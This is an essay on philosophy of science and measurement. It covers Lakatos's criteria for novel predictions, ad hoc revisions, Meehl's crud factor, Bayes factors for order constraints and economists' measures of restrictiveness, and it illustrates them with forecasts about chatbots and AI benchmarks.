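A prediction can be new without being novel in Lakatos's sense. If we already know that one swan is white, the theory that all swans are white leads only to more facts of the same kind, and Lakatos didn't count this as progress. By the same standard, someone who has found one chatbot that flatters its users makes no progress by predicting that the next one will too.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos counts a prediction as novel only if it doesn't also follow from earlier theories in the series, rival research programs or conventional wisdom. Edmond Halley observed part of a comet's path and used Newton's theory to calculate when and where the comet would return, which it did as predicted. Earlier astronomers might have noticed that a comet appeared at regular intervals, but they couldn't have predicted the time and place nearly so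 exactly. A forecast that AI systems will be better at mathematics next year fails this test, since almost everybody expects it. A forecast that they will get worse at one particular kind of problem might pass.

### Tacking on an unrelated claim

The three conditions have a loophole. Suppose a system with honesty training lies, and the researcher who had said that none would ever lie revises the claim to "No system with honesty training lies, except this one, and the price of coffee will double next year." If coffee prices unexpectedly double, the new claim meets all three conditions. It predicted a novel fact, it kept everything the old claim had got right, and observation confirmed the added prediction, but nobody has learned anything about why the system lied.

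Philosophers call this the tacking paradox. It also defeats Popper's test for ad hoc changes, as Votsis describes it in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*, because the coffee prediction supplies plenty of excess testable content. Lakatos admitted that he could answer the objection only by making a concession. He wrote that the additions must be connected to the rest "more intimately than by mere conjunction", a phrase he borrowed from Paul Feyerabend. He saw that this required a kind of simplicity, which he had hoped to do without because judgments of simplicity depend so much on taste.

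Other philosophers have made this kind of connection central. In *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, Schindler argues that ad hoc hypotheses lack coherence, rather than independent support. The coffee case is easy to decide, but in general it takes judgment to say whether two statements belong together, so Lakatos's test doesn't rest on logic and observation alone.

### Comparing a theory with a near-copy of its predecessor

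Worrall accepts Grünbaum's criticism of Popper but thinks that there was something right in the idea that science gains content. His repair begins with Galileo's law of free fall, according to which a falling body near the Earth's surface accelerates at a constant rate. On Newton's theory the acceleration is

a = Gm/r²

where G is a constant, m is the Earth's mass and r is the body's distance from the Earth's center. As the body falls, r shrinks and the acceleration grows, so the two theories contradict each other. But the Leaning Tower of Pisa is about 56 meters high and the Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometers. Over a fall from the top, the acceleration grows by less than two thousandths of one percent.

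Newton's theory therefore entails a near-copy of Galileo's law, in which the acceleration stays constant to within that tiny margin. The subclass relation does apply to Newton's theory and the near-copy, because Newton's theory forbids everything the near-copy forbids and also a great deal about planets and tides. Worrall points out that the relation doesn't hold in the other direction, because nothing resembling Newton's whole theory follows from Galileo's law.

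Sometimes the near-copy has the same equations and only their meaning changes. Augustin Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic ether, and derived equations for how much light a surface reflects. The mature form of James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism does without that ether but yields the same equations, now as statements about electric and magnetic fields. In the change from Newton to Einstein, the terms acquire new meanings and the old equations also hold only approximately. Worrall doubts that Einstein's theory has more content than Newton's in any clear overall sense. He does find it clear that Einstein's theory entails a close substitute for Newton's, and that the reverse is not true.

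How close a copy must be depends on the instruments available. Modern gravimeters can detect the change in gravity over one meter of height, so they can distinguish Galileo's law from its near-copy, which nobody in Galileo's time could do. The repair therefore compares theories relative to a margin of error that its user has to state.

Requiring a later claim to entail a near-copy of the earlier claim it contradicts is awkward when the claims are in words. Suppose an early claim says that chatbots endorse users' false statements equally often in English, Spanish and Chinese, and a later one says that they do so more often in languages with less training text. If the three languages differ in how much text they have, the claims contradict each other. The later claim seems to cover far more, but it doesn't entail a near-copy of the earlier one, because it allows the differences between the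 three languages to be of any size. Adding that the rates differ by less than one percentage point among languages with plentiful text could fix this. So a directional claim that replaces a claim of equality needs at least one rough number, or some other agreed limit on what counts as nearly equal.

### Predictions that played no part in building the change

When a single auxiliary hypothesis changes, Worrall gives up on comparing total content and asks how much additional support the amended system gains. That support must come from correctly predicting evidence that wasn't used to construct the amendment.

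The Neptune case easily passes this test. Adams and Le Verrier used the irregularities in Uranus's path to work out the new planet's mass and orbit, so those irregularities couldn't count in favor of Newton's laws. They did support the existence of an eighth planet for anyone who already accepted the laws. The sighting of Neptune was separate evidence and supported the laws and the planet hypothesis together.

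Le Verrier tried the same approach with Mercury, whose orbit also disagreed with the calculations. He proposed a planet closer to the sun, later called Vulcan. Logically, this change was the same as the Neptune one, because it kept Newton's laws and explained the discrepancy by predicting a planet that astronomers could look for. They searched the sky around the sun during eclipses and found no such planet. Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's orbit without one. In Lakatos's terms, both changes were theoretically progressive but only the Neptune one was empirically progressive, so excess content alone doesn't make a revision a success.

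Worrall's example of a bad revision comes from Immanuel Velikovsky, who held that a huge body had broken away from Jupiter and passed close to the Earth before becoming the planet Venus. He claimed these encounters parted the Red Sea and brought down the walls of Jericho. Other literate peoples should have recorded such upheavals, but some had not. Velikovsky explained that the events had been so terrible that these peoples suffered collective amnesia, but the only evidence of which peoples had suffered it was the gap in their records.

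Velikovsky's appeal to amnesia is hard to fault on content alone. The amended theory correctly implies that certain peoples left no record of the catastrophe, whereas the original theory, together with the natural assumption that scribes write down catastrophes, implied that they would have left one. A rule that credited a theory with every correct implication its earlier version lacked would therefore count the amnesia as an improvement. Lakatos could object that the gaps in the records were already known and so not novel, but a known fact can also support a theory if nobody had to adjust the theory to fit it. Worrall's requirement identifies the fault more exactly. Velikovsky used the gaps to decide who had forgotten, so the amended theory was bound to fit them, and it predicted nothing else that historians could check.

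A drawback of his requirement is that we have to know how the author arrived at the new version of a claim, as well as what the two versions say. Worrall leaves open two questions that Grünbaum raised. The first is whether a claim's independent tests must be known or need only exist in principle. The second is whether independent testability can be defined without relying on practical judgment.

### Excess content without numbers

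Ancient astronomers noticed that Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but sometimes slows, stops, moves westward for a while and then turns east again. A planet that circled the Earth at a steady speed would never do this. Ptolemaic astronomers therefore modeled Mars as traveling around a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose center moves around the Earth on a larger circle. They chose the size of the epicycle and the speed of the planet to reproduce the backward motion.

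Worrall shows that the epicycle for Mars was not merely an ad hoc repair, even though people now use "adding epicycles" to mean one. In the epicycle model, Mars moves backward when it is on the inner side of the epicycle, where it is also closest to the Earth. If we add the plausible assumption that a planet looks brighter when it is nearer, Mars should be brightest midway through its backward motion. Observations confirm this, and the astronomers hadn't used the planet's brightness to construct the epicycle.

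This is an ordinal prediction. It ranks Mars as brighter in the middle of its backward motion than at any other time in the cycle, without saying how bright it will be or how much it will brighten. An observer without instruments could refute it by finding that Mars was brighter while moving east. The epicycle therefore had correct excess content that could be stated and checked without numbers.

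Copernicus's rival theory did better with the same two facts. If the Earth and Mars both circle the sun and the Earth moves faster, the Earth regularly overtakes Mars. Mars then seems to slip backward, as a slower car does when we pass it, and it is also at its nearest and brightest. Copernicus didn't have to add anything to his theory to get the backward motion, so in Worrall's view his theory gains support from both facts, while Ptolemy's gains support only from the brightness. This comparison also requires no measure of total content, but the two sides must agree on the facts and on which of them each theory had to be adjusted to fit.

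### When a good revision forbids less

Bamford objects to the idea that a replacement should have more content. He uses an example from the philosopher Alan Chalmers, in which bread in a French village poisons the people who eat it and someone amends "All bread nourishes" to exclude that batch. Chalmers calls the amendment ad hoc because it is less falsifiable than the original. Bamford replies that if we add the report that the batch did not nourish, the result is no less falsifiable than the original, and more accurate. Ergot, a disease of the grain, caused the poisoning, and Bamford faults the amended claim for implying that bread from equally diseased grain would nourish people anywhere else. "Bread from healthy grain nourishes" also forbids less than the original, but it is what people needed to learn.

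His other example is Robert Hooke's law, published in 1679, that a spring's extension is proportional to the force on it. In the nineteenth century engineers found that materials stretched past a certain limit don't spring back, and that railway axles could snap after long service under loads they had once carried safely. Each discovery restricted the law to fewer cases. Bamford concludes that science progressed here by repeatedly reducing content.

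This is a strong objection to demanding more total content, but a weaker one to Lakatos's conditions. The restricted law forbids less than Hooke's did, but the engineers had also found that an overstretched spring stays stretched, which the unrestricted law forbids. We see a loss of content if we look at the law alone, and a gain if we look at everything the engineers then believed. People who retreat to a narrower claim about AI can make a similar defense if they also say what happens in the cases they have given up.

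### What a verbal claim must supply

The critic in the chatbot test claims that training any chatbot on human ratings raises the share of false statements it endorses. Then a French chatbot's share falls by three points after the training. The critic learns that experts rated its answers, and now claims that the training raises the share when ordinary users do the rating and lowers it when experts do. The revised claim contradicts the original, so the subclass relation can't rank them.

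Lakatos's test can still apply to contradictory claims, even when they predict only whether the share will rise or fall. The critic first has to list the chatbots for which the original claim was right and check that experts rated none of them. If experts did rate any, the revised claim loses some of the original's success. If the original claim had said how far the share would rise, the critic would also have to say how close the revised claim must come to those figures. The revised claim then needs a new prediction that follows from the revision, such as that the share will also fall in other chatbots with expert raters. A correct but unrelated prediction would not count. The prediction should also surprise people who hold the original claim or some rival view. This one would have surprised the critic, who used to expect a rise everywhere.

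The French result can't count as support for the revised claim, because the critic used it to make the revision. The critic should publish the revised claim, with a list of the results already known, before anyone tests the other chatbots, so that readers can tell which results were predictions.

Most important, the critic has to define "expert" without referring to the outcome. If experts are people with a degree in the subject of the statements, the revised claim will be contradicted when a chatbot has such raters and its share rises. But if experts are defined as people whose ratings make chatbots more truthful, no result can contradict the half of the claim about experts. The definition then protects that half from contrary evidence, as the appeal to amnesia protected Velikovsky's theory.

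## How much does a prediction of order or direction rule out?

A prediction that one chatbot will outscore another contains no number, but we can often say what share of the possible results it rules out. To do so, we have to supply an *outcome space*, which is an agreed list of everything that observers could find in a test. We also have to supply a *reference distribution*, which gives each outcome a weight before anyone consults the theory behind the prediction. The weights add up to one, and we measure the prediction's content by the total weight of the outcomes it rules out.

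The list removes the problem of infinitely many falsifiers because it specifies in advance which differences count. If the only outcomes on the list are "A scores higher" and "B scores higher", then "B scored higher while a tram passed" is the same outcome as "B scored higher".

### Counting orders and signs

If ties are impossible and every possible order has equal weight, "A will score higher than B" rules out half of the outcomes. Three chatbots can finish in six different orders, so a forecast of their full order rules out five sixths of the outcomes. In general, a full ranking of *k* items rules out all but one of the *k*! = *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1 possible orders.

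Bits are often a convenient unit for content. A claim that allows a share *s* of the possible outcomes has log₂(1/*s*) bits of content, so each additional bit halves the share allowed. When two claims concern independent events, their shares multiply, so their bits add.

| Claim | Share left | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 1/2 | 1 |
| A comes first of five | 1/5 | 2.3 |
| Full ranking of three | 1/6 | 2.6 |
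| Full ranking of five | 1/120 | 6.9 |
| Full ranking of ten | 1/3,628,800 | 21.8 |

A forecast that A will score between 60 and 70 percent leaves open a tenth of the scale, which amounts to 3.3 bits of information if all scores have equal weight. By this measure, a ranking of five chatbots contains about twice as much.

The same counting works for theories that predict only the direction of a change, as many do in economics. A new tax on sugar should raise the price that buyers pay and lower the quantity they buy. That is one of four possible combinations of rise and fall, so the prediction has two bits. If economists know only that demand for sugar has changed, they can predict that price and quantity will move in the same direction, but not whether both will rise or both will fall. That prediction leaves two of the four combinations, so it has one bit.

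Equal weights are often unreasonable. Suppose that the record score on some test has risen in 19 of the last 20 quarters, and that we use this frequency as the weight. Forecasts of another rise and of no rise are both directional and equally simple to state, but the first rules out only 5 percent of the weight, or 0.07 bits, while the second rules out 95 percent, or 4.3 bits.

### Five tests that may amount to one

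Suppose somebody predicts that A will beat B on all five tests in a set. If the results are independent, the prediction allows (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 of the possible outcomes. If the five tests always agree, it allows 1/2, because the first result determines the other four.

Real tests usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose the five differences between A's score and B's are jointly normal (they follow a five-dimensional bell curve), with an average of zero, equal spread and a correlation of one half between each pair. The prediction then leaves 1/6 of the outcomes, for a reason that needs no calculus:

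1. Draw six independent numbers from the same bell curve, and subtract the sixth from each of the other five.
2. Each of the five differences has twice the variance of a single number. Any two differences have one number in common, so their correlation is one half, as required.
3. All five differences are positive exactly when the sixth number is the smallest of the six.
4. Each of the six numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so this happens one time in six.

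The same argument gives 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* tests, so the effect of the correlation grows with the number of tests:

| Tests | Independent | Correlation one half | Always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| 5 | 1/32 (5 bits) | 1/6 (2.6 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 (20 bits) | 1/21 (4.4 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |

Developers compare AI systems on standard tests called benchmarks. If the same improvements in training raise scores on many benchmarks at once, a forecast that system A will beat system B on all of them rules out much less than the number of benchmarks suggests. If the score differences have a correlation of one half between benchmarks, a system that has won four tests will win the fifth with probability (1/6)/(1/5) = 5/6, so adding the fifth test to the forecast adds only about a quarter of a bit. To estimate the content of such a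 forecast, we would need to know how strongly the score differences between earlier pairs of systems were correlated across benchmarks.

The forecast "A will win the first four tests and lose the fifth" leaves 1/32 of the outcomes if the tests are independent, and 1/5 − 1/6 = 1/30 if their correlation is one half. It keeps almost all of its content, while the forecast of a clean sweep loses nearly half. When benchmark results are correlated, a forecaster can therefore rule out much more by predicting where the pattern will break than by predicting a clean sweep.

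### Meehl's worthless theories

Psychologists have long tested theories by predicting that one group of people will score higher than another. They calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they found. If the answer is less than 5 percent, they call the difference statistically significant and usually count it in the theory's favor. Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that a theory with no merit would pass this kind of test about half the time if the measurements were good enough.

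Meehl's argument starts from the premise that two groups of people are practically never exactly equal in anything. His example was the speed at which children name colors and the religion of their fathers. Religion is related to social class, and class to vocabulary and the wish to please teachers, so children whose fathers belong to different denominations will almost certainly differ a little in how fast they name colors. In data on more than 55,000 high school seniors in Minnesota, Meehl and David Lykken found statistically significant relationships in 91 percent of the possible pairs of 45 miscellaneous variables.

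Meehl then imagined one urn full of theories and another full of experiments. Somebody draws one of each at random, randomly labels the experiment's two groups "experimental" and "control", and pretends that the theory predicts a higher score for the experimental group. The theory has nothing to do with the experiment. But there is always some difference between the groups, and the random labels make either direction equally likely, so half of these predictions are true. As researchers improve their instruments and enlarge their samples, the share that passes the test approaches one half. The equal weights here come from the random labels rather than from mere ignorance about the outcome.

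Theories in physics more often predict a particular value, and better measurement narrows the range of results that count as success. Each time physicists halve that range, a successful prediction gains about one bit of content, while a directional prediction stays at one bit however precise the measurement. Meehl compared psychologists' successes to a weather theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

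Meehl later called this background of real but uninteresting relationships the "crud factor" in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990). He reported that when he and Lykken grouped the Minnesota data into 15 variables, all 105 pairs were significantly related. In another dataset of about 25,000 patients of each sex, men and women differed significantly on 507 of 550 questionnaire items, including "I like poetry."

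He also calculated how often a worthless theory would pass with ordinary samples. Suppose the average correlation between variables in a field is 0.30 and researchers compare two groups of 37 people, a size he considered typical. They will detect the difference about 64 percent of the time. If they picked its direction at random, they will be right half the time, so a worthless theory passes about one time in three, which is six or seven times the 5 percent that people usually have in mind.

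Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, restate Meehl's paradox as the claim that more precise measurement always weakens a test in psychology. Meehl's figures don't quite support this. With 37 people per group, a theory that gets the direction right passes 64 percent of the time and a worthless one passes 32 percent. With perfect measurement, the figures are 100 and 50 percent. In both cases a pass favors the better theory by two to one, which is one bit of evidence, but a failure counts far more against a theory when measurement is more precise.

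The decline that Meehl described does occur if the theory concerns effects much larger than the background. Suppose the background correlation is only 0.10 and a true theory concerns a difference of one standard deviation (a standard measure of how much scores vary). With 37 people per group, the true theory passes more than 99 percent of the time and a worthless one about 9 percent, so a pass favors the true theory by about eleven to one. With perfect measurement, the ratio falls back to two to one, because the test now also detects the background. The small sample had in effect set a minimum effect size that was not part of the theory.

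A prediction of direction rules out more if it also states a minimum size. Meehl imagined a theorist who can't predict an exact correlation but would regard anything below 0.35 as hardly consistent with the theory. How much this minimum adds depends on the reference distribution. If all correlations from −1 to 1 have equal weight, the claim allows 32.5 percent of them and has 1.6 bits of content, not much more than the claim that the correlation is positive. If correlations in the field follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same claim allows 4 percent of them and has 4.6 bits.

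The background therefore matters, and psychologists know surprisingly little about it. *Crud (Re)Defined* (Orben and Lakens, 2020) reviews how researchers have used Meehl's idea and finds that many misunderstand what the crud factor is. Researchers often invoke it to dismiss small effects they didn't want to find, although a real crud factor would be a problem for the whole discipline. The paper also discusses whether anyone can prove that the crud factor exists or estimate its size. The same criticism applies to anyone who dismisses a correct directional forecast about AI because it would have been right half the time anyway. They are assuming a particular reference distribution and should defend it.

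Meehl admitted that his argument was less convincing for true experiments, in which researchers assign people to groups at random. He still expected almost any treatment to have some effect, and said he would confidently predict a difference in color naming between hungry and well-fed people if the sample were large enough. The same is plausible for chatbots, since further training alters many of a chatbot's internal settings at once. The claim that training on human ratings raises the share of false statements a chatbot endorses therefore has about one bit of content for any single chatbot. Most of the content of the critic's claim *r* comes from the word "every". Tested on ten chatbots, the claim allows 1/1,024 of the outcomes if the chatbots respond to the training independently, and 1/11 if their responses have a correlation of one half.

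### Tests that reward a claim for what it excludes

Bayesian statisticians can test predictions of order in a way that accounts for how much they rule out. They compare hypotheses by the *Bayes factor*, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by the probability of the data under another. To test an order constraint, they start with a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown quantities and find what share of it satisfies the constraint. They then update the distribution on the data and find the new share. The Bayes factor for the model with the constraint over the same model without it is the new share divided by the old one.

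*Testing Order Constraints* (2014) gives the formula for a single unknown rate. Suppose judges compare chatbot A's and chatbot B's answers to ten questions and prefer B's answer twice. The unknown rate, *θ*, is how often they would prefer B in the long run, and all values from 0 to 1 start with equal weight. One forecaster claimed that *θ* is at most 1/2, and a bolder one claimed that it is at most 1/4.

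| | Share before | Share after | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *θ* is at most 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.9 |
| *θ* is at most 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 2.2 |

The bolder claim is still less probable, as it must be, but it gains more support. It is also easier to disconfirm. If the judges had preferred B four times, the Bayes factor would have been 1.5 for the cautious claim and 0.46 for the bold one, so the result would have counted against the bold claim.

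The new share can't exceed one, so the Bayes factor can't exceed one divided by the old share. This maximum is two for a simple directional claim, the same two-to-one limit as in Meehl's problem, and 120 for a full ranking of five items. On this method, a claim's content in bits is the most support any data could give it. *BFpack* (2019), which describes a software package for such tests, uses the old share to measure a constraint's complexity, with a smaller share meaning a simpler hypothesis.

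The choice of prior probabilities can cancel this reward for boldness or count it twice. Mulder (2026), in *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses*, notes that analysts commonly give all the hypotheses they test the same prior probability. Suppose one hypothesis is that A beats B on all five tests, which has a share of 1/32 if the tests are independent, and the data raise that share to 1/2. The Bayes factor against the claim's denial is 31. An analyst who gave both hypotheses a prior probability of 50 percent will report that the claim is 97 percent probable. Mulder considers the alternative of taking the prior probabilities from the same distribution that supplies the shares. The claim then starts at 1/32 and ends at 50 percent, and the Bayes factor is still 31. The difference matters for bold forecasts about AI, because giving them the same prior probability as their denials hides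 how improbable they were before the data.

### Hits, areas and distances

The more outcomes a prediction rules out, the less likely it is to be correct, and economists have proposed several measures that account for both content and accuracy. In 1991, Reinhard Selten suggested subtracting the share of possible outcomes a theory permits from the share of cases it predicts correctly. A directional forecast permits one of two outcomes, so if it is right 70 percent of the time, it scores 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. A ranking of three items permits one of six orders, so if it is right 40 percent of the time, it scores slightly higher, at 0.40 − 0.17 = 0.23. "It will rain or it will not" is always right but permits every outcome, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0.

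Selten's measure gives little credit for making a precise claim more precise. Cutting the permitted share from 1/32 to 1/1,024 adds five bits but raises the score by at most 0.03. Einsiedler (2026) explains in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that the measure also fails for theories that consist of a formula. The combinations of predictions that a formula can produce usually form a curve or surface with no volume in the space of all possible combinations. Such a theory then seems to exclude everything, even if it is flexible enough to come close to almost any data.

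Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, instead measure how far a theory's best fit is from hypothetical data. They generate many data sets at random, subject to a few background conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less, and fit the theory to each one. A theory that can fit almost all of them has low *restrictiveness*. In 2022, Fudenberg and other co-authors published a companion measure of accuracy, *completeness*, which is the share of the achievable improvement in predicting new data that a theory delivers.

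Both measures score a theory after someone has fitted its adjustable quantities to the data. Einsiedler argues that researchers' theories are more definite than this, because researchers have an idea of which values are plausible before they see any new data. In Einsiedler's framework, a theory consists of qualitative conditions, a formula, and a distribution over the formula's adjustable quantities. To score the theory, the analyst draws values from this distribution and uses them to make predictions, without fitting anything to the data.

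Einsiedler tested this on data from an experiment in Zurich in which 179 people said how much guaranteed money they would accept instead of each of 25 gambles. One gamble offered a 95 percent chance of 20 Swiss francs and otherwise nothing. Its average payoff is 19 francs, but people valued it at 15.16 francs on average. Someone who knows only the two prizes might guess the midpoint, 10 francs, so Einsiedler used midpoints as the baseline. The best achievable prediction was the average answer for each gamble.

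Einsiedler compared three theories. Expected utility theory says that people weight the utility of each prize by its probability. Cumulative prospect theory adds that they distort the probabilities, and disappointment aversion adds that they give the better prize more or less weight than its probability. Einsiedler took plausible parameter values from earlier studies. For prospect theory, the main source was a meta-analysis of 812 estimates from 166 papers. The average squared error was 133.69 for the baseline, 61.70 for the best achievable prediction and 87.56 for prospect theory with values from the literature, so prospect theory's completeness was (133.69 − 87.56)/(133.69 − 61.70) = 0.64.

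| Theory | Completeness when fitted | With values from earlier studies | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 0.97 | 0.64 | 66% |
| Expected utility | 0.62 | 0.52 | 85% |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.63 | 0.02 | 3% |

Expected utility and disappointment aversion have equally good best fits, but expected utility would have predicted most of what it fits, while disappointment aversion would have predicted almost none. Disappointment aversion's 3 percent is imprecise because the completeness score behind it has a standard error of 0.14, but even a score two standard errors higher would be well below those of the other two theories. Expected utility retains the largest share of its fit, but that fit is modest. Prospect theory predicted slightly better without any fitting than either rival did after fitting.

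The theories ranked differently on restrictiveness. With values from the literature, prospect theory and disappointment aversion both scored 0.956 on a scale from zero to one, and expected utility scored 0.877. So disappointment aversion ruled out as much as prospect theory, but it predicted hardly better than the midpoints.

### When counting and distance disagree

Einsiedler also scored a theory that contains no formula and makes only ordinal predictions. It says that people never value a gamble less than one that is plainly worse, such as a gamble with the same prizes but a smaller chance of the larger prize. Einsiedler drew 1,000 random sets of valuations, with each valuation somewhere between the gamble's two prizes, and none satisfied the theory. On a simple count, the theory therefore almost certainly allows fewer than 3 outcomes in 1,000 and has at least eight bits of content. Yet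 its restrictiveness was only 0.046, because fairly small changes would have made each random set comply.

The simplest directional claim shows the same conflict. Suppose A and B each score anywhere from 0 to 1, with all pairs of scores equally weighted. "A scores at least as high as B" rules out half of the pairs, but its restrictiveness on Einsiedler's scale is 1/16, because most of the pairs it forbids are close to pairs it allows. The guess that both will score exactly 0.5 gets 1/4, although it is the obvious guess for someone who knows only the range.

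Counting the outcomes a prediction excludes and measuring how far they are from the outcomes it allows are both reasonable. Counting treats a narrow miss and a wide one alike, which makes sense if the claim is strict and observers can tell who came out ahead. Distance is more useful if measurement is noisy, or if the size of the error matters to people who rely on the forecast. A prediction that one AI system will outscore another excludes half the outcomes by count, but if the two usually finish within a point of each other, it excludes very little that anyone would care about.

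Adding numbers to a verbal claim can change its content more than its author realizes. In a toy example of Einsiedler's, the theory is that an outcome is at least as high in a second situation as in a first, and never exceeds 0.7 in the second. Its restrictiveness is 0.08. Adding a formula that connects the two outcomes raises the restrictiveness to 0.19, and adding beliefs about the formula's one adjustable quantity raises it to 0.58. Most of the measured content comes from numbers that were not in the verbal theory.

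Velez and Brown (2019) show in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* that a theory can rule out much more than the ordinal condition it is meant to express. Many economists assume the ordinal condition that players in a game choose options with higher average payoffs more often. In one game with three options, this condition allows a player to choose the worst 3 percent of the time, the middle one 35 percent and the best 62 percent. The formula most often used to express the condition can't produce this pattern, because in that game it never gives the middle option more than a third. If we weight all correctly ordered patterns equally, that limit alone excludes a third of them. Velez and Brown proved that whenever some player has at least three options, every version of the underlying theory that always respects the order also rules out some correctly ordered patterns. They recommend comparing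 what the full theory rules out with what the ordinal condition rules out alone.

### Giving credit for scope

Popper's universality also has a counterpart in this framework. Einsiedler divides the situations under study into domains and weights each by its importance. Each theory comes with a stated list of the domains it covers and is scored only on those. Adding a domain to the list increases the theory's total restrictiveness if the theory rules out anything there, but increases its total completeness only if the theory predicts better there than the baseline.

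The Zurich subjects had also valued 25 gambles over losses. With parameter values from earlier studies of losses, prospect theory's completeness on these gambles was −0.29, which is worse than guessing the midpoints. When the two domains are weighted equally, prospect theory scores 0.17 for completeness and 0.94 for restrictiveness if it is applied to both gains and losses. If it is applied only to gains, it scores 0.32 and 0.48. The broader version rules out more but predicts less well, so the framework doesn't rank one above the other. The rule that people value a gamble at its average payoff did better than the broader version on both measures, scoring 0.44 for completeness and 1.00 for restrictiveness. Someone who claims that a finding about today's chatbots holds for all future AI systems makes a similar trade, but nobody can yet calculate how much accuracy is lost.

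### How much of the measure is arbitrary?

Popper held that any single scale of content must contain an arbitrary element. Numerical measures only partly avoid this objection, though they avoid it better for predictions of order than for most others. If A scores higher than B in percentage points, A also scores higher on any other scale that preserves the order of scores. A prediction that A will score higher than B has a probability of one half under any reference distribution that is symmetric between A and B and excludes ties. Under the same conditions for *k* items, a prediction of their full order has a probability of 1/*k*!. Neither figure requires a further assumption about how the scores themselves are distributed.

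Once a claim mentions sizes, the scale matters again. *Adjusted Priors for Bayes Factors Involving Reparameterized Order Constraints* (2015) shows that equal weights generally become unequal when analysts describe the same quantities in another way. For example, two rates might lie between 0 and 1, with the first no larger than the second. If all such pairs have equal weight, the claim that both rates are at most one half leaves a quarter of the weight and so has two bits of content. An analyst might instead describe each pair by the second rate and the ratio of the first to the second, and give all values of those two numbers equal weight. The same claim then leaves half the weight and has one bit.

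Einsiedler avoids this problem by comparing the predictions themselves, which stay the same however anyone labels the adjustable quantities. The analyst still has to make other choices, including the range of possible outcomes where there is no natural limit, the weights within that range, the measure of distance, and the rule for combining what a formula excludes with what the plausible values exclude. Einsiedler checked the effect of the combining rule on 21 comparisons between pairs of unfitted theories. Of these, 13 came out the same under any reasonable rule, and the other 8 depended on which rule was used.

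Some of this arbitrariness does no harm. If one claim forbids everything that another forbids and more, no reference distribution can give it less content, so counting never reverses the subclass relation. Counting also lets us compare claims that are not nested. "C, D and E will finish in that order" leaves 1/6 of the outcomes and "A will beat B" leaves 1/2 under every reference distribution that treats the chatbots alike, so people who accept that symmetry should agree that the first rules out more. They may still disagree about whether a forecast of the full order of four chatbots on one test rules out more than a forecast that A will beat B on all five tests. The first has 4.6 bits, while the second has 5 bits if the tests are independent but only 2.6 if they have a correlation of one half. It would be sensible to calculate both claims' content under every reference distribution that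 the disputants take seriously, and to say that one claim has more content only if it does under all of them.

Claims about future AI usually lack the information this calculation requires. Einsiedler could use a fixed list of gambles, a recorded range of answers and hundreds of earlier estimates. People who predict how unbuilt systems will behave rarely specify the tests, and there may be no comparable systems to show how often the predicted result occurs anyway or how closely one result follows another. Completeness can be calculated only after the results are in. Restrictiveness can be calculated earlier because it uses no observed outcomes, but somebody still has to list the tests.

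The content of even a simple forecast of order can depend heavily on that list. One such forecast is that AI systems will match the best human experts first in programming, then in chemistry and then in diplomacy. If all three events are certain to happen, there are six possible orders, and the forecast has 2.6 bits of content. If observers will stop in 2040 and some or all of the events may not have happened by then, there are 16 possible records: six with all three events, six with two, three with one, and one with none. A forecast that all three will happen by 2040 in the stated order allows only one of the 16 records and has four bits. A forecast that nothing will happen out of order also allows the records with programming and then chemistry, with programming alone, and with no events, so it allows four of the 16 and has two bits. These figures give every record equal weight, and anyone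 who already expects programming to come first would weight them differently.

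## Why do vague claims resist comparison?

The forecast about programming, chemistry and diplomacy has a definite number of bits only if observers can tell when an AI system has matched the best human experts. A contest might settle this for programming, but observers would probably still disagree about diplomacy long after the negotiations ended, and two honest observers could record the same events differently.

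Forecasts called vague can have several faults. Some faults leave a claim's class of potential falsifiers undefined, so we have nothing definite to compare. Others leave the class definite but small.

### Undefined content and small content

A sentence is *ambiguous* when it has several exact meanings. "All five systems will fail one of the ten safety tests" can mean that all five will fail the same test, or that each will fail at least one test, perhaps a different one. The sentence has no definite class of potential falsifiers until its author picks a meaning, but picking one is enough to fix the problem.

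*Vague predicates* have borderline cases. An example is "highly capable" in the claim "Every highly capable AI system will cheat on tests when it can." A system that outperforms experts in every field is highly capable, and a pocket calculator is not. A system that writes excellent software but can't plan a dinner is a borderline case, and learning more about it won't settle whether it is highly capable. If the first system could cheat on a test and didn't, it would clearly contradict the claim. If the borderline system did the same, nobody could say whether it contradicted the claim, so the class of potential falsifiers has some definite members but no definite boundary.

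*Unstated scope or date* can cause either problem. "AI systems will write most new software" has no date. If its author means "at some time or other", the class is well defined but empty, as with any existential claim. If the author means the next five years but doesn't say so, the class is undefined for everyone else. A missing date can also add content. "AI systems will never write most new software" rules out more if it covers all future years than if it covers only the next five.

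*Hedges* also vary in how definite they are. "Larger models tend to make fewer factual errors" has definite content if "tend to" means "in more than half of comparisons", though it has less content than the unhedged claim, which a single exception would refute. If nobody states a proportion, the content is undefined. "Other things equal, larger models make fewer factual errors" covers only pairs of models that match in everything but size. If the author lists what has to match, such as training data and method, the claim is definite, though few pairs may qualify. Without a list, a defender can dismiss any counterexample by pointing to another difference between the two models.

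*Auxiliary hypotheses left for later* are the most damaging of the five. Suppose somebody claims that a chatbot will stop inventing facts once it has had enough training. If they say in advance how much training is enough, a chatbot that still invents facts after that much training contradicts the claim. Otherwise, they can look at the results and say that any chatbot that still invents facts has not had enough training.

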